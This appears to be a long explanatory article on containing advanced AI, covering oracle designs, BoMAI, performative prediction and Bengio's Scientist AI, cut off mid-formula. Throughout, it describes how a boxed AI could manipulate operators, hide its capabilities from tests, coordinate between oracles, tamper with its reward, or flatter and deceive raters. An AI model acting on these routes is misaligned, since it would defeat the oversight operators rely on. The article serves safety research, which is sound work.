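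Real computers also have finite memory, unlike the ones in the theorem. In principle this makes every question about their programs answerable, but the number of possible states doubles with each bit of memory. A program with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so nobody could check them all. A time limit helps more, since developers can ask what a program does within an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that in the worst case, a checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program for that hour, so developers might as well run it in a sandbox.

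Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) applied the same mathematics to AI design in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Since no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, they argued that developers should build alignment into the architecture and guarantee that the system always halts. The HaltHarm proof depends on programs that might never halt, so it does not apply to such a system. The system could still cause harm, however, as the drug system would if it printed a poisonous molecule and then halted.

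The public presentation of the theorem left out most of these limits. In the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That holds for an algorithm that must judge every possible program correctly.

### Yampolskiy's change of standard

Yampolskiy (2020), who had earlier helped to design protocols and containers, argued in *On Controllability of AI* that full control is impossible and that the most people can hope for is "Safer AI". He described capability control as a temporary measure at best. Computer scientists normally try to establish that a problem has a solution before working on it, and he complained that researchers had spent years on the control problem without first establishing that it has one.

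Yampolskiy's earlier work was not optimistic. In his 2012 paper, as Alfonseca and colleagues quote it, he wrote that nobody should ever let an AI out of its box "regardless of circumstances". Chalmers praised the paper but doubted this rule, because he thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually and it would be better if the first one were benign. Yampolskiy meant his protocol only to gain time, but by 2020 he was asking for complete safety, arguing that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

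Every box fails by that standard, including Yampolskiy's own, but the standard is too strict for deciding what to build. If a box cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1%, the high stakes would be a reason to want it. Yampolskiy is right, however, that a developer who treats the remaining 1% as zero is making a serious mistake.

Yampolskiy also deliberately chose the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for it would cover every easier case. But a method that cannot hold the strongest possible system may still hold a weaker one. He gave the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which developers can verify line by line and control completely.

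### Boxes for weaker systems

Every system built so far lies between the tic-tac-toe program and a self-improving superintelligence, and for most of that range these arguments are much weaker. A system that is no better than a skilled person at persuasion or hacking may fail to talk its way past the chemist or find a flaw in the sandbox. Developers can also pause it between messages, so that it gains nothing from thinking quickly, and restrict the programs it submits to a form that a cautious checker can handle. Such a box might hold long enough for the developers to finish their tests.

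A box may also fail for ordinary reasons, and AI agents that were not superintelligent have recently broken out of test environments. Developers also have to know that the system is weak enough for the box they have built. Alfonseca and colleagues argued from Rice's theorem that no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. The argument rules out only a test that works on every possible machine, and developers can still measure their own system. But Babcock and colleagues expected an unsafe system to falsify such tests, and a system that hid its strength would end up in a box designed for a weaker system.

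## Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles: the case for changing the reward

Boxing an AI matters less if the system gains nothing by escaping, and Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to achieve this by changing the reward. Their counterfactual oracle receives reward only when nobody reads its answer, so manipulating a reader gains it nothing. Their low-bandwidth oracle could still gain reward through manipulation, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators already consider safe. Two years later, Michael Cohen and two colleagues described a learner that shares a sealed room with its reader and receives no further reward once the door opens.

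### Why a perfect box is not enough

Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case model assumes that the box is perfect, but that at least one of the oracle's possible answers, called e, would eventually lead the operators to release the oracle. Nobody has to know what e is. It could be a bribe, a threat, or good advice with a side effect that takes years to appear.

Suppose the drug company scores each answer between 0 and 1. A fairly good molecule scores 0.7 and an excellent one 0.95. A system that got out could take over the scoring and give itself 1. By assumption, no ordinary answer scores as much, so a system that maximizes reward chooses e, even if it has no dislike of people. Making it better at chemistry doesn't help, because an answer that scores 0.99 still earns less than 1.

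Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on the oracle's intelligence, because a solution for the hardest case would also cover the easier ones. Yampolskiy later chose the hardest case for the same reason. The operators could make e worthless by shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer, but then the oracle would get no reward for any answer and would have no reason to be accurate. They need some occasions on which the oracle is rewarded for accuracy but can't gain anything by manipulation.

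### The counterfactual oracle's reward

A random draw supplies those occasions. Suppose the drug company wants to know what its share price will be in three months:

1. The oracle gives a number.
2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event happens.
3. Usually it doesn't. The oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the number.
4. Occasionally it does, and nobody ever sees the number. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, takes the actual price from a source that the operators chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

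Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where:

- E is the erasure event.
- I_E equals 1 if the erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
- F is the true value of whatever the question is about, here the share price.
- o is the oracle's answer.
- S is a proper scoring rule, a formula for scoring forecasts under which the best expected score comes from reporting one's true expectation.

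A common proper scoring rule is the negative squared error, S = −(F − o)². If the price is equally likely to end at 10 or 20, an answer of 15 misses by 5 either way and scores −25. An answer of 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −50. The oracle does best by giving the average, 15. More generally, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is a proper scoring rule for any strictly convex function g with slope g′. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the negative squared error plus F², which the oracle cannot affect.

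The best answer under this reward can be derived in a few steps. E(F) means the expected value of F, and a vertical bar means "given that".

1. If no erasure happens, the reward is 0 whatever the oracle answered. Only the erasure case can make one answer better than another, so the expected reward is the probability of erasure times E(S(F, o) | E).
2. If an erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o cannot change F. The expected value of F is then the same for every answer. Call it m, so that m = E(F | E).
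3. With the squared error, the expected score is −Var(F | E) − (m − o)². The first term measures how unpredictable the price is, and the oracle has no influence over it.
4. The second term is at its highest, 0, when o = m. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the value to expect if nobody ever reads the answer.

The probability of erasure multiplies every answer's expected score equally, so it can be very small without changing which answer is best, as long as it isn't zero.

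The escape answer e no longer has an advantage. If people read it, the oracle has already received its reward of 0 and shut down. If an erasure happens, e is just a bad forecast. This holds only if the oracle cannot influence the draw. Under the squared-error reward, a scored answer earns at most 0, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do better by preventing them than by forecasting well.

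The format allows more than single numbers. Operators can ask many questions under one draw and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability, using a rule that gives higher scores to confident answers that turn out right. The oracle then does best by naming the most likely outcome and reporting its probability honestly.

However, the automatic system has to be able to score the answer to every question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody still tests the treatment and the result reaches the scoring system. A drug company would have to commit to running a trial without having seen the forecast. It could ask whether a molecule is "promising" only if it first decided exactly what would count as promising.

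The operators also have to resist repeating a question after its answer is erased. A chemist in that position will be tempted to ask a second oracle. If the first oracle can predict this, its answer will describe a world in which she reads the second oracle's forecast and acts on it, rather than the world she wanted to know about, in which nobody reads either forecast.

### When readers change the outcome

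Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment on forecasts that affect what they forecast. They invented 26 companies and trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict each company's profit. The baseline profits, which the companies earned if nobody read the prediction, were 25 for the first company, 24 for the second and so on down to 0. If the public read the prediction, investors and customers responded, and the profit became 0.7 times the baseline plus 0.6 times the prediction.

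For a company with a baseline of 6, the network learned to predict 6, which is correct if nobody reads the forecast. Once people read it, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The formula implies that each published forecast falls short by 30% of the baseline. In the experiment, the error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on public ones.

Scoring the public answers instead would remove this error but bring back the problem that the design was meant to solve. Suppose the oracle keeps replacing its forecast with the last result:

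| Published forecast | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The forecasts climb toward 10.5, the only solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 10.5 is a self-confirming prediction, meaning that it comes true because people read it and respond. It is more accurate than the counterfactual answer, but only because the oracle has moved the company's profit to match its forecast.

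A higher profit is harmless, and the small network could not have planned one. But a self-confirming prediction may also harm the people who read it. Suppose the drug company needs new investors to finish a trial. If the oracle predicts that the trial will finish, investors put in money and it does; if it predicts failure, they stay away and the trial stops. Either forecast would be accurate, so a reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer the one that helps patients.

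A capable predictor could find much stranger self-confirming forecasts. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong argued that a predictor cannot act directly but can lead its readers to do things they would never have thought of. How far this goes depends on whether the AI can explore such unusual predictions well enough to find one, and on how strongly they confirm themselves compared with mundane ones, which he thought very hard to judge.

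The counterfactual oracle avoids all this, but its answer describes a world in which nobody read it, and the person reading the answer is not in that world. Armstrong acknowledged this in *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered prizes for good questions to put to these oracles. How much it matters depends on the use. If the oracle forecasts that a hospital will run out of a drug in March and the hospital orders more, the forecast turns out wrong but was still useful. But an investor who buys shares on a profit forecast of 6 needs to know the actual profit, which will be different.

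Regular use makes the answers even harder to interpret. If investors came to rely on a monthly forecast, a month without one might alarm them. The oracle would then be predicting an alarmed market, which differs both from a market that receives the forecast and from one that never had an oracle.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked whether the design needed a reward function or could use a simple sequence predictor instead. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a sequence predictor would work. It receives a series of observations, such as quarterly profits, along with its own past predictions, and predicts the next observation. Each erasure adds a special marker to the record. The operators always ask for the best prediction assuming the marker has just appeared, even when they will read the answer.

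If they drop that assumption, they get the self-confirming prediction. Armstrong suggested comparing the two predictions to estimate how manipulative a forecast might be. For the company with a baseline of 6, the predictor would give 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it. The gap shows how far publication could move the result. A wide gap doesn't prove manipulation, since a good flood warning also changes how many people drown. But operators could use it to decide which forecasts to check more carefully before publishing them.

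### The cost of erasure and the security of the score

The oracle learns only from the answers that nobody sees. If 1% of answers are erased, 1,000 scored answers require about 100,000 questions, which would take a company asking ten questions a day 27 years. Raising the rate to 10% cuts the total to about 10,000 questions, but the company loses one answer in ten. Scores also arrive late, because the oracle can't learn from a question about the share price in three months until those three months have passed.

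A 2019 forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes this as an ordinary machine learning method with some unusual precautions. The system keeps learning while in use. The correct answers it learns from come from a source it cannot influence, and a random draw decides which questions become training examples. The post quotes Christiano's argument that the draw should happen after the system has answered, because a system that cannot predict the draw cannot behave differently on the questions used for training. That would help with a system that behaves well only while somebody is checking.

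But an unpredictable draw restrains a system only if it is trying to get a high score. If a system were trying to escape for some other reason, a 1% erasure rate would leave a 99% chance that somebody reads its message.

Christiano made a related objection in the discussion below *Contest*. He wanted an argument that training will find a system with the desired property, rather than an inference that a trained system won't manipulate because manipulation earns no reward. The reward formula determines which answers score best, but training may still produce a system that pursues something else. The derivation of E(F | E) does not address that possibility.

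The scoring system is another weak point. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed in stating their result that the oracle cannot manipulate this system. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that a physical machine computes the score. He argued that making this machine very hard to hack has the same problem as a box, because the operators are still running a system that searches for ways to hurt them. The reply was that the scorer can be extremely simple, since it only has to hold the answer in protected memory and measure its distance from the true value once that arrives.

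That reply works well for a share price, because the scorer only has to subtract one number from another. It works less well for a page of text, because judging whether two pages mean roughly the same thing takes another AI model, which a cleverly written answer might fool.

A secure scorer can still receive corrupted data. The 2019 post describes an oracle that predicts a hostile government or AI will take control of its reward. It would then give answers that suit whoever will be scoring them, at the expense of the people asking. One contest participant also noticed that such an oracle cannot warn of a disaster that would destroy its scoring system, because no score would arrive. Operators would therefore be wrong to take its silence as reassurance.

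Other people's oracles may also cause trouble. Suppose several investment firms each run a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market, and each makes its own random draw. When one firm's forecast is hidden, the others are still public and still moving prices. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that the oracles would then learn from outcomes that other oracles had influenced, and might make manipulative predictions after all. The firms could prevent this by sharing one draw, so that all the forecasts are hidden together, but competitors would have to agree to it.

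### The low-bandwidth oracle

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle read every answer, with no erasures, and the oracle can earn reward from what happens afterwards. They protect themselves by restricting it to a list of permitted answers that excludes any that might lead to its release. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If the operators want more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones. The safety of these longer lists depends on that estimate, which nobody knows how to make with any confidence.

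The list also forms part of the question. Suppose the drug company lists 32 molecules that its chemists already know how to make and handle, and asks which will perform best in next month's tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested a reward for questions of this form:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of answers on the list and r(o) is the rank the chosen answer turns out to have. The best of the 32 molecules earns 31/31, or 1, the second best earns 30/31, and the worst earns 0.

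The operators don't need to know in advance how they will recognize a good answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a list of research projects from which the oracle picks the one most likely to succeed. The operators fund that project and another chosen at random, wait, and reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have done, even if that judgment is entirely subjective. A counterfactual oracle can't easily use this method, because after an erasure nobody knows which project to fund. In *Contest*, Armstrong proposed that the operators commit to funding two random projects after any erasure and ask the oracle which project would most consistently outperform a randomly chosen one.

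Because people read the answer, the problem of self-confirming predictions returns. If the oracle names a stock, investors may buy it and make the oracle right. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it. The choice among the 32 molecules comes close, since reading a molecule's name doesn't change how tightly it binds.

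The reward has to cover one question at a time. If the oracle also gained from later rewards, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together amount to a dangerous message. Yampolskiy's yes/no protocol has the same weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling the reward for each answer before asking the next question, so that the oracle gains nothing by using one answer to prepare for another.

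Sometimes the operators can't check and reward one answer before they need the next. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the other half. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward the first oracle, shut it down and safely question the second. If the first half means nothing without the second, both rewards depend on the combined message. The operators have vetted only the 32 answers each oracle can give, not the 1,024 combinations, so each oracle can supply half of an escape message and share in the result.

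The same problem arises in chemistry. A company could find 32 compounds and 32 additives safe individually and still not know whether the 1,024 mixtures of one compound with one additive are safe.

The oracles might be able to cooperate without a channel between them. If two were built alike, each could work out what the other would probably do and choose its half to match. A participant in the 2019 contest tried to prevent this by randomly varying the number of oracles and their starting conditions, and by giving them no information about the outside world, but he wasn't sure his design was safe.

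### A learner in a sealed room

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that a system could be made to optimize for one question at a time. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, specified a complete learning algorithm, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and tried to prove that it would come to behave this way. "Myopic" means that it maximizes reward only within the current episode.

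The computer and a human operator are in a sealed room with one door. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

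If BoMAI persuaded the operator to go out and seize a power station, he could begin only after the episode had ended. By then BoMAI would have received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so it gains nothing by acquiring power outside the room. Shutting down the counterfactual oracle before anyone reads its answer serves the same purpose, but BoMAI's operator can read, discuss and reward answers during the episode.

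BoMAI has to learn how its environment works. It considers a very large set of possible models and acts on the one that currently seems most probable. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn more that way. Cohen and colleagues proved that the mentor's share of episodes shrinks toward zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, which they call human-level intelligence.

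The safety proof had to address the possibility that BoMAI could believe it is maximizing either the number the operator enters or the number finally held in the computer memory cell where the reward is stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both beliefs fit all of BoMAI's experience equally well. But under the second belief, BoMAI would benefit from tricking the operator into starting, after he leaves, some process that alters the cell.

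Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by penalizing memory. To predict the operator's rewards, a model needs to track only the room during an episode and can update its picture of the rest of the world after the door opens. Predicting the effects of a plot outside the room also requires tracking the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. BoMAI gives a model a lower starting probability for each extra memory cell it uses during an episode. If each cell halves the probability, twenty extra cells cut it about a millionfold.

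They proved that, as this penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. By "harmless" they mean models in which the rewards of an episode do not depend on what its actions cause outside the room. The proof requires several assumptions:

- The true description of the world, and of the mentor, is among the possibilities that BoMAI considers. This makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.
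- Every sufficiently accurate model that includes effects through the outside world uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The memory assumption is plausible but has little direct support. Cohen and colleagues looked at AI agents that had done well on a public set of test tasks and found that their memory use rose with the size of the environment. They offered this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, but it does little to show that the assumption would hold for a model of the entire world.

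The result also holds only in the limit, after BoMAI has had as many episodes as it needs. Cohen and colleagues expected BoMAI to be safe much earlier, because it would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, still offers only informal arguments about this earlier period.

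Even if every assumption holds, the operator may not get good answers. BoMAI earns reward by convincing him, so a false answer is enough if he can't tell it is false. In a forum discussion of the BoMAI paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the cryptographer Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. BoMAI has no ambitions outside the room, but its reward stops if it says "yes" and he leaves. It therefore has a reason to say "no", even if he will die without treatment.

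Christiano thought this was the main obstacle to using such a system in competition with others, because people whose advisor only sounded right would soon fall behind those with less restricted ones. Cohen and colleagues replied that a system without outside ambitions gives its operators time to experiment. If they find a mistake in one proposal, they can go back into the room and ask for the best argument against the next, which makes them better judges. This is a reasonable answer for errors that somebody notices in time, but it would not have saved Wei Dai's patient.

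### The 2019 contest for useful questions

These restrictions leave open whether anyone would want the answers. Armstrong tried to find out by offering $1,000 for questions that were both safe and useful. He asked entrants to say how long an episode would last and how the operators would score the answer. The entries included these:

| Question | Design | How to score the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will the best posts on an AI safety forum be? | Counterfactual | Compare the predicted posts with the ones people write |
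| What message would you most want to send back from a week ahead? | Counterfactual | After an erasure, write the message a week later and compare |
| How will the open questions on a forecasting site turn out? | Counterfactual | Count the points that the forecasts would have earned |
| Which line of criticism of this safety plan is most worth pursuing? | Low-bandwidth | Pursue it and a random alternative, and judge which helped more |
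| Where is there evidence of the most serious crime now under way? | Low-bandwidth | Search the place and rate what turns up |
| Where is the most serious bug in this program? | Low-bandwidth | Have experts look there and rate what they find |

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. He wrote that the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize and shared the low-bandwidth prize, for his idea about crime, with the entrant who had proposed criticizing plans.

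Under the winning idea for the counterfactual oracle, the drug company could ask which molecule its chemists would choose after two more years of work if they never saw the oracle's answer. In 99 cases out of 100, the company would get the result of two years' work immediately. In the remaining case, the chemists would do the work, and the automatic system would compare their choice with the oracle's.

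But the oracle learns only from those remaining cases. A thousand scored answers would take a thousand two-year projects, so the company would have to train its oracle on quick questions and hope that the skill carried over to slow ones. The answer would also be only as good as the chemists' own work, mistakes included. That would still be very useful to a company that wants its own research sooner, but it wouldn't produce a discovery beyond the reach of its staff.

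The low-bandwidth questions have less potential but look easier to use. If an oracle points to a line of code or a criticism of a plan, experts can judge the bug or the criticism for themselves. People have to write the list of possible answers first, so the oracle can only direct their attention, but this is useful because attention is often scarce. The question about crime is powerful for the same reason, and Wei Dai noted that it could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

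Another entry asked a low-bandwidth oracle to choose the best course of action from a list written by people. A participant called cousin_it saw a danger. Suppose that a hostile AI is about to appear, that one option on the list would stop it, and that the AI, if it won, would give the oracle the maximum reward. The oracle would then get the most reward by recommending a different option, so a short list doesn't make the answer safe if the choice is important enough.

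The same participant won $150 for finding a flaw in his own entry, in which the oracle predicts the message its operators would write a week later if they never saw its answer. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message instead, and the oracle would predict that message and show it to people in the present. A chain of such messages, each relaying the next, could carry an AI's instructions back from much further in the future. He proposed that after an erasure, the operators should use no oracles until the period covered by the erased forecast has passed. This would break the chain, but an AI that appeared within the first week could still send a message back to the present.

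## Predictors with no stake in the outcome: the later case for AI that only answers

The counterfactual oracle protects its readers by hiding some of its answers and rewarding the oracle only for those. Other researchers thought that an AI that only answers questions was a sound idea but needed a better predictor. They wanted a system whose training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers, so that people could read every answer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has developed this idea furthest at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose research he leads.

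### How a machine that only predicts could steer events

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described the main worry in a 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A startup builds a machine that answers any question with its best prediction and is trained only to reduce prediction errors. But people act on the answers. If several answers would each come true once announced, the machine has to give one of them, and it might favor those that make the world easier to predict.

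In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes described an extreme form of this worry. They noted that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones where everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI. Asking the oracle to choose the prediction that is best for people would bring back the problem of teaching it human values.

A reward for accuracy can also discourage useful answers. The forum entry *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely to come true once somebody makes it. A system scored on its published forecasts would lose points for warning of a drug shortage that hospitals then prevented.

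Training on prediction might not produce a system that exploits any of this. Developers would probably train an oracle on historical data, where its answers had no effect on the outcomes. A system that ignores its influence would fit such data as well as one that uses it, so training could produce either. Rubi and Johannes called the system they wanted "consequence-blind", meaning that it chooses its answer as though that answer could not affect the rest of the world. They thought such a system was unlikely to arise by default and knew of no training method that would make it more likely.

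Two days after Demski's story appeared, John_Maxwell (2019) suggested a more hopeful possibility in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*: the machine might know of a famous device called the Predict-O-Matic without identifying that device as itself. It would then have no reason to use its answers to change anything.

Such a machine might still produce self-confirming predictions. To forecast the market, it would have to predict what the famous device will announce, and that device would be doing the same calculation. Rubi and Johannes thought this reasoning could lead to a self-confirming answer, though not necessarily one chosen for a purpose. They proposed having the oracle assume that the announcement comes from a much simpler system with a fixed set of probabilities.

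### What scoring rules can and cannot guarantee

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues distinguished two kinds of success for such predictions. A performatively optimal prediction gets the best possible score once its own influence is counted. A performatively stable one is the best prediction for the world that results from publishing it.

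Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, applied this distinction to oracles that forecast probabilities. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After publication, the true probability of a run becomes

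f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points.

Suppose the newspaper uses the quadratic scoring rule. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. A forecast of 100% scores 1 if the run happens and −1 if it doesn't. The formula gives these expected scores:

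| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Forecasting that a run is certain earns the best score. That forecast is off by 5.4 percentage points, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it. An AI that maximized this score would probably cause the run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

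Changing the rule helps only in some cases. Oesterheld and colleagues proved the following:

- For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast where a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when readers respond only weakly.
- Under mild assumptions about how readers respond, a best-scoring forecast that leaves some chance to every outcome is almost never exactly accurate.
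- Weak influence limits the error. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, if raising the forecast by 10 points moves the true probability by at most 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 5 points.
- For yes/no questions, if the operators know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like.
- With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do that.

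The rules for yes/no questions are also impractical because they reward accuracy very unevenly. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with a sufficiently strong guarantee has this kind of imbalance. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a narrower model that includes audits and covers only yes/no forecasts.

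A more promising approach is to change how the system uses the score. The developers can hold the outcome fixed while they adjust the forecast, then see how readers respond and repeat. If the newspaper starts at 50%, the true chance of a run is 47.6%. It publishes that number next, and the forecasts fall toward 10%. If it starts at 70%, they climb toward 90%. Either way, the forecast becomes accurate without being selected for making the world predictable. But the chance of a run now depends on the number the newspaper happened to start with.

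### Language models as predictors

Language models look like good candidates for a disinterested predictor. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a large existing collection, and what the models write later does not affect that collection.

Evan Hubinger, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and two others explored this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Their approach is to give a model the beginning of a document from an imagined situation and let it predict the rest. The drug company could supply the title page of a review article, dated ten years from now, on the enzyme it wants to block. If the model predicts well enough, it will write what scientists would probably have learned by then.

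However, a model that accurately predicts a brilliant future article may be predicting what another AI would write, and that AI may be hostile. A participant in Armstrong's contest had found the same flaw in his own entry about messages from the following week. The company could describe a world where nobody builds advanced AI, but the model might assign that description a low probability.

### Goals acquired in training

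The approach also assumes that a system trained to predict only predicts. Training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, but many different internal processes can produce the same outputs. The resulting system might pursue some other goal and predict well because doing so serves that goal. Researchers call such a system an inner optimizer, and during training it could look exactly like an honest predictor.

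In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described two ways today's models may acquire goals that nobody intended. First, people wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, and a model that imitates the text reproduces those patterns of pursuing goals. Second, developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools and giving answers that human raters approve of, which makes the rewarded behavior more likely. A model can sometimes get approval by flattering or deceiving the raters. After training, Bengio wrote, the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. He was describing behavior and made no claim about consciousness.

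LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same reasoning to ordinary chatbots. Developers train an assistant to please its user, so training rewards answers partly for their effect on the user. A chatbot may therefore have a stake in how people respond even if it only answers questions.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in 2025. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into the ability to affect the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, each a matter of degree. The design is meant to combine high intelligence with limits on the other two. One component generates ideas, and a neutral estimator evaluates them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summed up the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

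Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the estimator in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They criticize earlier oracle research for trying to contain an already fully formed superintelligence. They want to train the system inside the box, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop any preferences.

The training data first go through a step called contextualization, which labels each record as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source and date. Nearly all ordinary text is labeled as communication acts.

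If a company announces that a drug works, the record becomes "the company claimed that the drug works", which is true even if the drug is useless. The predictor has to treat "the drug works" as a separate, unknown statement and estimate its probability.

Suppose that 10% of the company's drugs work, and that it issues an enthusiastic press release for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. Such a release should raise the probability that the drug works from 10% to only about 14%. Given the opening lines of the release, a model that imitates text would continue with praise for the drug.

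The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a set of starting assumptions (the prior) and all the data. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which reaches zero only when the predictor matches the posterior. A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that could account for the data. Whenever the data include someone's claim that X is true, the Explainer must include X itself among these possible facts.

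Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor facts over imitation because one fact can explain many records. If a drug works, that helps explain trial results, doctors' notes and press releases in several languages. An explanation based only on what people tend to say would need a separate account of each source. This argument seems plausible for drug trials but less reliable in subjects with few measurements and much repeated opinion.

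### How training leaves out consequences

LawZero uses the term "consequence invariance" for training that gives a predictor no reward for the effects its answers have on the world. This mainly requires developers to train on a fixed dataset and to avoid training several versions and keeping the one whose answers had the best results. If they later learn what happened after an answer, they may add the outcome to the data for a future training run as an ordinary record.

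The predictor can still predict the effects of its own forecasts. During training, it learns to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if we publish a forecast of 10%?" It treats publication as an outside intervention, and the predicted effects do not feed back into its training.

In the bank example, this would let the predictor identify 10%, 60% and 90% as the three accurate forecasts. Separate software, which LawZero calls the scaffold, would choose among them using a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule were to minimize harm, the scaffold would choose 10%. People still have to decide what counts as harm, but they can see where the decision is made.

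Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. The definition covers any exchange of future events that leaves the past unchanged and makes no difference under the prior, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. For each such exchange, the training process must treat a predictor and its exchanged version the same way.

They illustrate this with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn, partly in response to the published forecast. A predictor that satisfies the definition cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because swapping left and right would turn that target into −5. It could still steer the marker back to zero, which the swap leaves unchanged.

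So the mathematical protection covers only outcomes that have suitable counterparts, and real disasters rarely have an equally likely counterpart. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such exchanges exist. They also say that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behavior and that its exact relationship to the practical rules still needs study.

### The safety bound

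Training that leaves out consequences could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues tried to limit the probability of this.

Their argument includes a guardrail that uses the predictor to check its own answers. The designers define a harm in advance, and the predictor estimates the probability of that harm if the system gives an answer and if it gives none. If the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more, the system withholds it. For example, an increase in probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

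A predictor counts as dangerous if the risk of harm remains too high even with the guardrail in place. The main theorem is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

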